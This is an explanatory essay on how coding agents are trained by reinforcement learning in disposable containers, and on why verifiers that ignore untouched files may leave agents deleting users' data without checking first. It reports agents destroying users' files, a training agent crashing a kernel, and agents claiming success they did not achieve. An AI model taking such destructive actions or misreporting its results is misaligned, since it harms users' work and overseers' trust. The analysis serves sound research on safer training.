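# Fresh containers in the reinforcement learning of coding agents, and the gap between training machines and users' machines

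## Containers, coding agents and the question of clean training machines

Coding agents are AI systems that work on a computer by running commands. They edit source code, install software, run tests and delete files. Developers commonly train them on small throwaway machines, with a new one for each exercise. Customers then run them on ordinary computers that hold years of work.

The routine cleanup command `git clean -fd` works in folders managed by Git, the program most programmers use to record versions of their code. It deletes every file and subfolder that Git has no record of, except those the owner has told Git to ignore. In a training container one minute old, it removes nothing of value, because the folder holds a fresh copy of some project and perhaps a few files left over from installation. On a laptop that someone has used for three years, it may delete a spreadsheet of results,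 a half-finished script and the only copy of some notes, none of which the owner had added to Git. Packt's *Clean*, part of a programming textbook, counts this among "the few truly destructive commands", since the files do not come back. Git's manual also lists an option, `-n`, that only shows what the command would delete, which is a useful ten-second check on the laptop but unnecessary in the container.

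A user's laptop has *existing state* that the container lacks, meaning files, data, settings, credentials and running programs that were on the machine before the agent began. Agents have overwritten and deleted a fair amount of it on users' machines. One explanation is that an agent trained only on clean machines has had no occasion to learn to check what is there before deleting it. People tend to accept this explanation because it is plausible, without asking what would count as evidence. Judging it requires some knowledge of how the agents and the training machines work.

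### The model and its harness

A language model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a *harness*, a program that runs the model's commands, returns the output to the model and asks the user for approval where the settings require it. At Anthropic, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions in a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a command, such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of commands.

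OpenAI tells developers that its shell tool (a shell is the program that accepts typed commands) works only with models trained to propose shell commands, such as GPT-5.2 and later models. An agent's command-line habits therefore come at least partly from training, so it makes sense to look there for the source of bad habits.

At the start of a session, the model has very little information about the machine. In Bolin's account, the opening prompt states the file and network permissions, the current folder, the name of the user's shell and any standing instructions the user has written. The model has to run commands to find out anything else about the disk. When it doesn't, it acts on a *default assumption*, an unchecked premise that the machine is like a new installation, for example that a folder is empty or a name is unused.

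According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the same terminal. The harness can restrict this. Claude Code has one setting in which it asks before every file edit and shell command, and another in which a classifier (a separate automatic check) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. The least restrictive option is what users know as *full-access mode*, in which commands run with the user's own rights and no sandbox (an enforced limit on what they can touch). Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so file edits can be undone, but changes to a remote database or a live website can't be undone this way.

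### Images and containers

SUSE's *Terminology* defines an *image* as an unchangeable, static file. It holds a snapshot of files and settings from which a computer can start any number of identical containers. A *container* is an isolated set of processes (running programs) with its own view of the filesystem, started from an image. A container shares its host's kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, while a virtual machine boots a whole operating system with its own kernel. According to Flavio Copes' *What a container is*, this is why a container starts in a fraction of a second.

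Containers are so disposable because they are built from stacked layers. Docker's *Storage drivers* explains how this works in Docker, the best-known container software. An image is built from a text file of instructions called a Dockerfile. Each instruction that changes files adds a layer, which records only its differences from the layer beneath. These layers don't change after they are created. When someone starts a container, Docker adds a thin writable layer on top, which holds every new file, edit and deletion. If a program in the container edits a file from the image, Docker first copies the file into the writable layer, and the edit is made to the copy. If a program deletes such a file, the container no longer sees it, but the file stays in the layer below.

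Removing a container deletes its writable layer but leaves the image unchanged. So even if an agent deletes everything it can reach in a container, the next one from the same image will start complete. In Docker's walkthrough, five containers share one image of 7.75 megabytes, and each container's writable layer starts at zero bytes. Data that has to outlive a container belongs in a *volume*, a separate store outside it.

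The shared kernel is the weak point in this arrangement. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform where the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains its agents. One agent there searched every folder on the machine for a piece of text. The search reached `/proc`, where Linux presents the kernel's own data as if they were files, and one of those files triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. A crash like that can take down other people's experiments, so careless commands in training do sometimes have consequences, though the platform's engineers are the ones who deal with them.

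### Tasks, episodes and rewards

For training, developers prepare a *task image*, which holds what one task needs: a repository (a project's code with its history), the software the project depends on, and tools. Epoch AI, a research institute, has analyzed the images of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in Python projects. These images are for measuring agents, but they illustrate the pattern clearly. A typical one starts from a standard Ubuntu Linux and adds a Python environment with the right packages. It also has a copy of Django, a web framework, in the folder `/testbed`, as the code was before the project's developers merged the fix.

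The *Overview* of Harbor, an open format for coding-agent tasks, defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script. Tasks in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark for terminal work, also include a reference solution that shows one valid approach, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

An *episode*, or rollout, is one attempt by the agent at one task, from the starting state to the final reward. (Harbor's *Core Concepts* calls this a "trial".) The training system starts a container from the task image and passes the instruction to the model, and the model and harness begin the same loop as on a user's machine. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for terminal agents, the model issues one command per turn and gets back the output with a note on whether the command succeeded. Its instructions tell it to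 use non-interactive flags, which stop a program from pausing to ask a question. These flags make sense in a container, where nobody is there to answer, but on a user's computer they can skip questions such as "overwrite this file?"

When the model signals that it has finished, the *verifier*, usually a test suite, turns the result of the episode into a reward. In *Meta-Task* (2026), where a model writes the training tasks, the test script records a 1 if the tests pass and a 0 if they fail. *Meta-Task* also requires each task's Dockerfile to provide all the data, dependencies and settings the task refers to, so that a fresh environment needs nothing else. After the verifier has run, the system can throw the container away.

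Last comes the *policy update*, the step at which the model changes. (The policy is the model considered as a rule for choosing the next action.) The example in Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* has the model attempt each task eight times, with a fresh environment for every attempt and one run of the verifier at the end of each. The training algorithm in the example, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the eight attempts with one another:

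advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

Suppose three attempts pass and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.625 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.375. The update changes the model's parameters to make the text of the passing attempts, including the commands, more likely and the text of the failing attempts less likely. The standard version also divides the advantages by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes their size but not their signs. The next batch of episodes then begins in new containers.

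A training container is clean only at the start of an episode. Huang and colleagues point out that edited files, installed packages and running services persist during the episode, and later commands run on the changed system. An agent that breaks its own tools halfway through may well fail the task as a result. Harbor also allows multi-step tasks, in which the agent builds on its earlier work. So agents do encounter disorder in training, but they created much of it themselves within the previous half hour.

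### A claim in two parts

"Clean training machines cause the damage" runs together two claims that could be true or false independently.

One claim, the default-assumption claim, is that agents come to believe certain things by default because those things are always true in training. The folder was empty and the name was free in every episode, so an agent that skipped the check did just as well as one that made it, and finished sooner.

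The other claim, the side-effect claim, is that agents do not learn to be careful about side effects, because harm to existing state never lowers the reward. A *side effect* is a change the agent makes without being asked to.

An agent that overwrites the user's settings by saving its own under a common filename, without checking, has acted on a false belief, as the default-assumption claim predicts. But an agent that lists a folder, reads the names of forty files it did not create, and deletes them to free disk space knew the folder was not empty. If training is to blame for that deletion, it is because deleting other people's files never carried a penalty.

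Typing slips are easy to misclassify. Someone who wants to delete the folder `~/build` but types `rm -rf ~ /build`, with a stray space, has told the computer to delete the entire home directory (`~`) and then a folder called `/build`. An agent can make the same mistake. It involves no belief about the machine, so it doesn't support the default-assumption claim. It bears on the side-effect claim, because a penalty for such losses might have taught the agent to write out full paths or double-check deletion commands. In the Django container that Epoch AI describes, the home directory holds little beyond two setup scripts and a start-up file that activates the right Python environment, and the project is stored elsewhere. Losing those files might make a test fail, or it might go unnoticed.

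"Always true" should be "nearly always true", because a developer may put clutter into some of the task images. "Never lowers the reward" should be "rarely lowers the reward", because the harm can break something that the tests check. The dispute is then about how often these exceptions occur, and few developers publish those figures.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The *state gap* is the difference between the existing state agents encounter in training and in use. A developer could narrow it by filling task images with old files and half-finished work, and if the default-assumption claim is right, agents would learn to look first. But unless the verifier also checks that the old files survive the episode, an agent could still learn to inspect them and then delete them.

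Other explanations for the harm don't depend on clean training machines. The text that models are trained on before reinforcement learning includes many installation guides written for new computers. Users give vague instructions or turn off approval prompts. People also wipe their own disks by accident, so these mistakes can happen without any container training. Calling clean machines a cause means claiming that the same model, trained the same way on cluttered machines, would have done less harm.

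Hardly any of the available evidence tests that comparison directly, and no single kind is conclusive. Design documents show what the training machines contain and what the verifier checks, but not what the model learned from them. Theory can establish that a reward that doesn't measure some kind of harm gives the model no reason to avoid it, but only if nothing else in the training gives it one. Comparing a task image with a working computer shows how large the state gap is, but not whether it matters.

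Evidence from use has different problems. A survey of public reports can sort the losses by type, which can suggest whether false beliefs or carelessness are more common. It cannot give a rate, because people don't post about sessions in which the agent deleted nothing. Reports of single cases sometimes include a full record of the commands, which is the best way to tell whether the agent checked before it acted. They often also include an apology in which the agent explains its actions. That explanation deserves little weight, because the model generates it afterwards from the same record that everyone else can read. Developers' own measurements come closest to an experiment, because a developer can change the training and count the destructive actions before and after. However, a new model usually differs from the old one in many other ways too.

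## How training systems build and discard a machine for each task

Each episode on DSec, DeepSeek's training platform, begins with a request for a machine. Huang and colleagues give a short example in which the training program requests a container from an image labelled `sphinx-9658` (Sphinx is a program that generates documentation for Python projects). The request specifies four processor cores, 4,096 megabytes of memory and `root`, the Linux administrator account, as the user. It allows downloads from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and blocks npm, the JavaScript counterpart. The program then runs `echo hello world` and stops the container. A real episode has many more commands but begins and ends the same way.

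### One episode on DSec

DSec first picks a server by drawing a few healthy ones at random and taking the least busy. It then assembles the container's files there from read-only layers. The bottom layer is a base image with the operating system and a programming language, for example Ubuntu with Python 3.10. The *workspace* sits above it and holds the task's repository and its required packages. One or more *toolkits*, such as DeepSeek's own harness, come next, and the usual writable layer goes on top.

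DeepSeek keeps the layers separate because they change at different times. In one week of early 2026, its containers drew on 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces. If each task's layers were combined into one image, engineers would have to rebuild every image containing the old harness whenever a new version came out. With separate layers, they rebuild the toolkit once and later containers use the new version. The sampled images range from 4.1 to 12.1 gigabytes, but a running container reads only 4% to 13% of that data. DSec therefore fetches a file's contents only when something in the container opens it.

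The agent then works as `root`, so it can change or delete nearly anything in the container, and file permissions seldom stop a mistaken deletion. DeepSeek's DSec preserves the agent's changes until the episode ends. When another job takes over the graphics processors that run the model, DSec freezes the container's processes and frees their memory, then resumes them at the next command with everything in place. About 90% of containers use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they requested, because they sit idle while the model writes its next command.

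After the tests, the training program stops the container. If the program has crashed or is no longer tracking the container, a timer stops it after an idle limit, which is 300 seconds in the printed example. The server then frees the local disk space that held the writable layer. In DeepSeek's sample, the median container lasted 17.4 minutes, but one in a hundred lasted more than three hours.

A single unit of DSec, about 160 servers, creates and discards about 3 million of these machines on a typical day, with about 380,000 existing at once at the peak. Many are small virtual machines, which DeepSeek uses for tasks that need stronger isolation. The system creates an average of 35 machines a second, but more than 5,000 a second in bursts, because a training batch needs all its machines at about the same moment. One job can request up to 32,000. On a smaller scale, a stress test of *Orchard*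 (2026), an open-source training framework, created 1,000 sandboxes, ran four commands in each and deleted them, all in 26 seconds.

At that speed, there is no reason to clean up a used machine. DSec makes an exception for short, stateless jobs, such as compiling a program. These run in existing containers, and DSec makes only a best-effort attempt to clean up between jobs, so leftovers from an earlier one could survive. But each job is a single call, so no agent spends long exploring the container.

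### Making task images by the thousand

Because a hundred thousand workspaces are too many to prepare by hand, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) describe an automatic method in *SWE-rebench*. Most later collections of coding tasks use variations of it. They started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from more than 30,000 Python repositories on GitHub, and kept about 153,400 candidates that resolved a reported issue and came with tests.

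For each candidate, the system takes the commit, or recorded version of the code, from before the fix. A language model reads the project's README and setup files and writes an installation recipe. If the recipe fails, the model gets the error log and tries again. Once the installation works, the system runs the pull request's tests twice, once without the fix and once with it. At least one test must fail without the fix, every failing test must pass with it, and tests that passed before must still pass. If these conditions hold, the system builds the final image and records the exact version of every package so that anyone can recreate the environment.

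About one candidate in seven qualified, for a total of 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The method found a working installation recipe for at least one task in only 31% of the repositories.

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenSWE, a larger collection of 45,320 environments from about 12,800 repositories. The system copies each repository into the image with the right commit already selected, so the build doesn't need access to GitHub. It checks that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it, then stores the image in a registry for reuse. Construction cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. The team spent another $576,000 on trial runs to find the environments that were neither trivial nor unsolvable, and ended up with roughly 9,000.

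Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese developer StepFun trained a model specifically to build these machines, which they describe in *DOCKSMITH*. In 39.72% of tasks on a benchmark of environment construction, the model produced a machine on which the tests failed and then passed as they should. This was the best result in their comparison, ahead of much larger general models. The rate was 51% for Python projects and 16% for C++. They used the model to help collect more than 30,000 working environments, covering over 20 programming languages.

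A project that the builder fails to install from scratch never becomes a training task, so all the training tasks use software that a short script can set up on an empty machine. Working computers have many programs that can't be set up this way, such as one that runs only because somebody once installed an old compiler by hand.

DeepSeek has agents build environments interactively, in the same sort of container that later agents will train in. When a builder has finished, DSec saves the changes as a snapshot, and new machines can start from it. The builder's temporary files and abandoned attempts could have given those machines some natural clutter, but Huang and colleagues remove them before packing the snapshot, because a reference answer might be among them. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, hides a repository's history from the agent during the episode, as one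 of several defenses against agents finding grading information. Both precautions are sensible, but they make the training machine emptier than a used one would be.

Tasks for terminal agents, such as repairing a service or converting data, are often not based on a pull request, so language models write the whole task, including the instruction, the starting files and the verifier. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) has 37,484 tasks of this type, compared with 3,255 in *Endless Terminals*. *T1* (2026) used about 15,000 such tasks for reinforcement learning. In a typical task, the agent must search hundreds of commits for the one that introduced a defect, fix the defect and prove that the fix works.

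The machines for these tasks come from templates. The builder model in *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) extends a standard base template instead of writing a Dockerfile from scratch. *Terminal-World* (2026) uses a general-purpose sandbox instead of a separate image for each task. A setup script prepares the sandbox, and other models write the starting files, generate them with local tools or fetch them from the internet. An agent in such a sandbox finds files it didn't create, but each is there because the task calls for it.

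*TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark, reconstructs 5,035 tasks from recordings of terminal sessions on real computers. A model works out from the reference solution which packages and programs the commands need, and writes a Dockerfile that provides them. The Dockerfile omits whatever else was on the recorded computer, since the commands run without it.

This describes the public part of the field. Most frontier laboratories, the companies with the strongest models, do not publish their training environments. Fu and colleagues complain that industrial systems are "opaque with unreleased infrastructure". DeepSeek's report describes the platform in detail but gives little information about what is inside the hundred thousand workspaces. OpenAI has disclosed that it simulated edits by a user in some of its training, but has not released the environments. NVIDIA is more open. According to its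 *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, part of the training recipe for its model Nemotron 3 Super, the task images come from publicly downloadable collections. Claims about the machines used to train Claude or GPT are mostly extrapolated from public examples like these. This is reasonable because the engineering pressures are the same, but it could be wrong for any particular model.

### Why every attempt starts from the same state

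A test is useless as a reward if its result for the same code changes from one day to the next. Tests of real software break easily when their environment changes, so Badertdinov and colleagues record exact package versions. *TerminalWorld* likewise rebuilds each task in its own Docker container to remove "environmental indeterminism".

Identical starts also make it fair to compare attempts at the same task, as the training algorithm does. NVIDIA uses 16 tasks per training step and 32 attempts at each, so each step needs 512 containers. If one of the 32 attempts at a task started with a full disk and failed for that reason, the update would make its commands less likely, although they may have been as good as those in the other attempts. When an attempt fails because the infrastructure broke, Du and colleagues keep it in the batch but give it a weight of zero, so that it has no effect on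 the model.

Separate containers also let agents work in parallel. Thirty-two agents fixing the same bug in the same folder would overwrite one another's edits, so each gets its own container. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one server.

The host also needs protection. NVIDIA's recipe is for shared computing clusters where ordinary users have no administrator rights, which rules out Docker. It uses Apptainer, a container program that gives each attempt a temporary writable layer in memory but separates processes less strictly than Docker does. An agent that ran `pkill`, a command that ends programs by name, could end the training run. NVIDIA therefore intercepts `pkill` and the similar `killall` before they run, and a watchdog stops programs that use too much memory. DeepSeek puts its containers inside virtual machines, which adds a barrier between the agent's commands and the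 physical server.

These purposes require only that every attempt start from the same state, so the machine need not be empty and can be as messy as the developer likes. For example, *SWE-Residual* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, gives an agent a machine on which an earlier agent has tried and failed to solve the same task. For its terminal tasks, the evaluation replays the earlier agent's commands in a fresh environment and saves the result, including the programs that are still running. Every new attempt then gets its own copy of that machine, including the old shell history and other leftovers.

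A developer could prepare a training machine in the same way, with three years of somebody's files on it, and start 32 identical copies. This needn't take much storage, because on a platform like DSec, engineers could build a home directory full of old documents once, as another read-only layer, and add it to thousands of tasks. The need for identical starts therefore explains why developers throw the machines away, but not why the machines are bare. More likely, they are bare because a task image contains only the files that some step of the build needed, and no step needs somebody's old documents.

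### What the verifier inspects

Whether an agent loses reward for damaging something in its container depends on what the verifier inspects, which varies among public systems.

In one common design, only a patch, a text file that lists line-by-line changes to code, leaves the container. *SWE Agentic RL*, part of the documentation for the training framework PSRL, describes this design. The agent inspects, edits and tests the repository in one Docker container and submits a patch. The system then starts a second container from the same image and applies the patch there. It runs tests that failed before the patch and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The grader can also reject patches that make forbidden changes.

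In this design, nothing inspects the agent's own container. The patch contains changes to the project's code, including deletions of files that Git tracks, and the agent loses its reward if those changes break a test. All other changes are discarded with the container, so an agent could delete the whole home directory just before submitting and still get full marks. Breaking its own tools earlier in the episode can still make the agent fail the task, but the agent doesn't need other people's files to complete it.

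Starting a second container takes time. *Sandman* (2026), a service that has created millions of sandboxes, tried preparing the grading sandboxes in advance. This shortened the wait for a grader but took up more processor time, and paired runs did not establish that training as a whole was faster.

Other systems run the tests in the container where the agent worked. Du and colleagues define the reward as

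r = V(s<sub>T+1</sub>), which is either 0 or 1,

where T is the number of turns the agent took, s<sub>T+1</sub> is the state after the last one, and V is the task's verifier. More kinds of damage can reach the reward this way. If the agent has uninstalled a package, filled the disk or left a program running on a network port that the tests need, the tests fail and the reward is 0. The formula makes the verifier look more thorough than it is, though. V takes the state as its input, but a test suite reads only the files it uses. Du and colleagues also mount their grading tools read-only, so the agent can't break those even by accident.

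Broken attempts get zero weight so that a crashed server doesn't count against the agent. But if the agent itself crashed the sandbox with a reckless command, and the system classified this as an execution failure, it would drop the attempt from training instead of counting it as a failure. The agent could then lose its reward for small damage but receive no penalty for the worst damage. How often this happens depends on how well the system distinguishes crashes the agent caused from server crashes.

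Terminal tasks usually need checks on the machine's final state, because the result may be a running service or a converted file rather than a patch that can be copied out. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* runs a private verifier on the workspace after the agent finishes. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) uses the same kind of check to catch agents that claim success without achieving it. The verifier in *T1* reports each assertion separately, which allows a finer reward than pass or fail.

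Checks of this kind could cover existing files. A verifier can look anywhere on the disk, and a developer could have it confirm that every file from before the episode is still there and unchanged, except for those the task was supposed to alter. But the rules for writing verifiers work against this, each for a respectable reason:

- *Terminal-World* requires every test to fail on the machine's initial state, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. A test that checks only whether an old file has survived would pass on the initial state, and would go back for repair.
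- *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* accepts a task only if its private tests add no requirement that the instruction leaves out. "Don't delete the other files" could easily count as one, since few instructions bother to say it.
- In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), the model that writes the tests evaluates strictly the interfaces and behaviors that the prompt specifies.

Under rules like these, a file that the instruction doesn't mention rarely has its own test. Tasks built from pull requests do somewhat better, because they include tests that passed before the fix and must still pass after it. Those tests protect the existing behavior of the project's code, but not unrelated files such as a folder of photographs beside it.

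The table works through some examples. It assumes that the harm doesn't stop the agent from finishing the task.

| What the agent does | Patch tested in a new container | Tests in the agent's container | Checks of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a tracked source file that the tests use | Reward lost | Reward lost | Reward lost if a check runs that code |
| Uninstalls a package that the project needs | No effect, as the new container has the package | Reward lost if the tests use it | Reward lost if a check uses it |
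| Stops a database that was running | No effect | Reward lost if the tests need it running | Reward lost if a check needs it running |
| Deletes notes in the project folder that Git doesn't track | No effect | No effect unless a test reads them | No effect unless a check looks for them |
| Overwrites a settings file in the home directory | No effect | No effect unless a test depends on it | No effect unless a check depends on it |

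The last two rows resemble users' complaints, and the answer there is usually "no effect", whichever design the developer has chosen. Moving the tests into the agent's own container helps mainly with damage to software.

### Training without Docker

Large numbers of containers take a lot of storage and time to prepare, and some researchers have tried to do without them. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a private folder on the training server instead. It uses `chroot`, a Linux command that makes one folder look like the entire filesystem to the programs inside it. The system copies in the repository, resets it to the right commit and adds a ready-made set of Python packages. For 50,000 tasks, this took 13.5 gigabytes of storage, compared with 295 for the container images. With the smallest model, preparation time fell from 89 seconds to 24. The agents learned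 about as much as they did with containers. After reinforcement learning, the smallest model's score on a standard set of 500 coding tasks rose from 5.8% to 9.2%, compared with 5.2% to 8.6% with containers.

The private folder holds no more existing state than a container would, but the programs in it need some system directories, so Yuan and colleagues attach the server's own. Their examples include `/root`, the administrator's home directory, and `/mnt`, where administrators usually attach extra disks. They also attach a shared Python installation. An attached directory is the original under another path, so unless the operator makes it read-only, an agent that deletes something there permanently deletes it from the server, for every other task as well. In that respect, the container-free machine is closer to a user's laptop than a container is. The agent wouldn't learn from such a deletion,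 however, because the reward depends only on the final patch. Yuan and colleagues warn that their isolation is weaker than a container's and unsuitable for untrusted code.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) go further in *SWE-World* and don't run the project's code at all. Their agent works on a real copy of the repository, where it can take simple actions such as listing, searching and editing files. When it tries to run a program or a test, a language model predicts the output. A second model reads the final patch, writes a simulated test report and decides whether the patch passes. Sun and colleagues trained both models on recorded output from real Docker containers.

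The predictions are good enough to train on, though not exact. A coding agent solved 68.4% of the benchmark tasks with real output and 60.2% with predicted output, and the best reward model agreed with the real tests 77% of the time. An agent trained this way, from imitation through reinforcement learning, solved 55.0% of the tasks.

*SWE-World* doesn't bring in existing state either. The workspace starts as a repository at a given commit, and the design is meant to avoid setting up the rest of the computer. It also loses side effects that a container would keep until the episode ends. When the agent runs code, the model returns only the printed output, error messages and an exit code. If the agent runs a Python script that empties a folder, the model may report success, but the files will still be there when the agent next lists the folder.

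## What reward earned in a fresh container can and cannot teach

Because most verifiers ignore files that the task doesn't mention, an agent that looks inside a folder before emptying it usually earns the same reward as one that doesn't look. It may earn slightly less, since some training systems penalize extra steps. On a user's computer, looking first can prevent the loss of years of work.

### When a check pays for itself

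The following model is an invented illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An agent is about to run a risky command, such as emptying a folder or saving over a file. It can act at once, or it can check the target first and spare anything valuable it finds. Finishing the task is worth 1, and the check costs c in time or extra text. With probability q the target holds something valuable, and destroying that costs L. On average:

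value of acting at once = 1 − qL

value of checking first = 1 − c

Checking pays only when qL is greater than c.

Suppose c = 0.02 and L = 100. In a fresh container q = 0, so acting at once yields 1 and checking first yields 0.98. On a working computer where one target in a hundred holds something valuable, q = 0.01, so acting at once yields 0 and checking first still yields 0.98. The two choices break even at q = 0.0002, or one target in 5,000, so a user should want the agent to check even if almost every folder turns out to be empty. Acting without checking is therefore the best policy on the training machines but the wrong one for this user.

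The two claims about clean machines also concern different terms in the model. The default-assumption claim is about q, which is zero in training if there is nothing to find, and the side-effect claim is about L, which is zero in training if the verifier doesn't check what the agent destroyed. If either term is zero, raising the other achieves nothing.

Even a developer who raises both is limited by a pass-or-fail reward, because the most an agent can lose is 1, however valuable the files would have been to somebody. With L = 1, checking raises the expected reward only when q is above 0.02. The developer would have to set up the containers so that more than one risky command in fifty would destroy something valuable, or make the penalty for destroying it much larger than the reward for finishing.

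People can also ask the owner, but training can discourage agents from doing so. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent that Microsoft trained in a harness deliberately built without permission dialogues. Any reply that doesn't call a tool counts as the final answer and ends the episode. An agent that stops to ask whether it may delete some files therefore ends the episode with its work unfinished, and will probably fail the tests.

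### Older work on side effects and wrong goals

AI safety researchers have studied both factors in the product qL. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. If the reward measures only dirt, the robot saves time and loses no reward. They called this a negative side effect, and argued that an objective covering one part of a large environment implies indifference to the rest.

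Nobody can list everything a robot mustn't break, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes more general remedies, such as a penalty for changing the environment. It also suggests that a penalty learned on one task might carry over to others, because knocking over furniture is bad whatever the robot's task. Deleting strangers' files is likewise bad whatever a coding agent is working on.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. They intended the agent to learn to get the coin, but simply going right earned the same reward throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skillfully to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way.

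In a fresh container, the rules "delete the build folder" and "delete the build folder if it holds only build output" are as hard to tell apart by their results as the possible goals were in CoinRun training. But the CoinRun agent had the coin on its screen and ran past it, whereas a coding agent that skips the check never finds out that the folder holds other files.

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the agent miss it less often. This lends some support to the objection that the whole argument wrongly assumes training machines are all clean. Some terminal tasks begin with a broken service, a full disk or a network port already in use. If a few exceptions are enough, agents trained on many such tasks should also check the state of other machines before acting on them.

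In these tasks, what is already on the machine is often the obstacle. The agent earns its reward by stopping the program that occupies the port or by clearing the disk. This training would plausibly produce an agent that looks first and then removes whatever is in its way. Such an agent would less often delete a folder's contents because it wrongly believed the folder was empty, but it would delete files it has seen and considers dispensable about as often as it would without the training.

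### How a penalty of 0.02 can become a full-sized signal

Whether a difference of 0.02 matters in practice depends on the training algorithm. In GRPO, the deciding step is the division by the spread of the group's rewards. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, give the full formula:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + δ)

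The standard deviation measures spread, and the tiny constant δ, one millionth in some systems, prevents division by zero. The algorithm applies the resulting advantage to every token (a word or word fragment) that the model wrote during the attempt.

Suppose eight attempts at a task all pass. Four looked inside a folder before clearing it, and a length penalty lowered the reward for each of those four by 0.02. The table shows the calculations for this invented case and three others for comparison.

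| The eight attempts | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass; four checked and lost 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Checked −1, acted at once +1 |
| All pass; no length penalty | 1 | 0 | All 0 |
| Four pass and four fail; no length penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passed +1, failed −1 |
| Four fail; of the four that pass, two checked and lost 0.02 | 0.495 | 0.495 | Acted at once +1.02, checked +0.98, failed −1.00 |

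In the top row, the update discourages the careful attempts exactly as strongly as it discourages the failed attempts in the third row, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies a trivial difference by a hundred. Without the length penalty, this row would give no signal in either direction. In the bottom row, where some attempts fail, the update encourages checking almost as strongly as acting at once, because both led to a pass.

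So the strong push against checking comes from tasks that the agent always solves, and these become more common as it improves. Du and colleagues also use eight attempts per task. In one of their runs, the share of tasks where all eight attempts had the same result rose from 44.7% to 51.4% between the first and last pass through the tasks, because the share solved every time grew by more than the share never solved fell. Their reward has no length penalty, so these groups of attempts had no effect on the model, but with a penalty many of them would have affected it.

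The algorithm can't attribute the lost 0.02 to the check, so it makes everything in the slower attempts less likely, including sensible edits. Over many groups, the effect on those edits tends to cancel out because they also appear in the fast attempts, but the effect on the extra steps doesn't.

Larger penalties can reverse the signal even when some attempts fail. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works through a group of six answers to a mathematics question, three of them correct. After a length penalty, the correct answers earn 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones earn 0. The longest correct answer, at 0.2, is below the group's average of 0.255, so its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17 and the update discourages it. The paper's method compares correct answers only with one another, so that a long one gets less encouragement but is never discouraged. A cleanup that includes a dozen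 checks before its first deletion could need the same protection.

### Which systems charge for a check

The example requires a training system that penalizes length, divides by the standard deviation and keeps groups in which every attempt passes. Published systems differ on all three. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model for a code editor was trained, and *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes the training of a model that judges code by running it.

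| System | Length penalty | Divides by standard deviation | Limits on an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Yes, beyond a set number of steps | Yes | Maximum number of turns |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, on successful attempts, from the third of five rounds | Yes | Half reward for a correct attempt that hits a limit |
| Cursor | Yes, on text, tool calls and turns | No | Maximum length |
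| *Beyond the Verdict* | Yes, for three spells of 20 training steps | No | 30 tool calls, 30 minutes |
| Du and colleagues | No | Yes | Maximum turns and text |
| Sun and colleagues | No | No | 150 turns, 90 minutes; half reward if the agent never submits |

Only the system of Golubev and colleagues has all the features used in the example. Its penalty is zero up to a threshold number of turns and then grows linearly, reaching 1 at the maximum. A correct fix on the last permitted turn therefore earns 1 − 1 = 0. If the threshold and the maximum were 50 turns apart, each turn past the threshold would reduce the reward by 0.02, the value of c in the model above. There is no penalty for a check below the threshold, so the effect doesn't occur in short tasks.

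Kim and colleagues avoid this by discarding groups in which every attempt has the same test result before they take length into account, so a group of eight passing attempts has no effect on the update. The length penalty still affects groups with mixed results, where a short check makes little difference.

Cursor stopped dividing by the standard deviation because of the problem shown in the example. When all attempts are equally correct, according to its report, "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted". Without the division, the advantages in the example shrink from ±1 to ±0.01. *SWE-Master* (2026) also leaves out the division, but to keep differences in task difficulty from biasing the updates.

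A weaker pressure against checking remains at Cursor, because its penalty counts tool calls and turns directly. For a weighted total x of text and steps, the penalty has the form

C(x) = ((1 + kx)<sup>1−p</sup> − 1) / (k(1 − p)),

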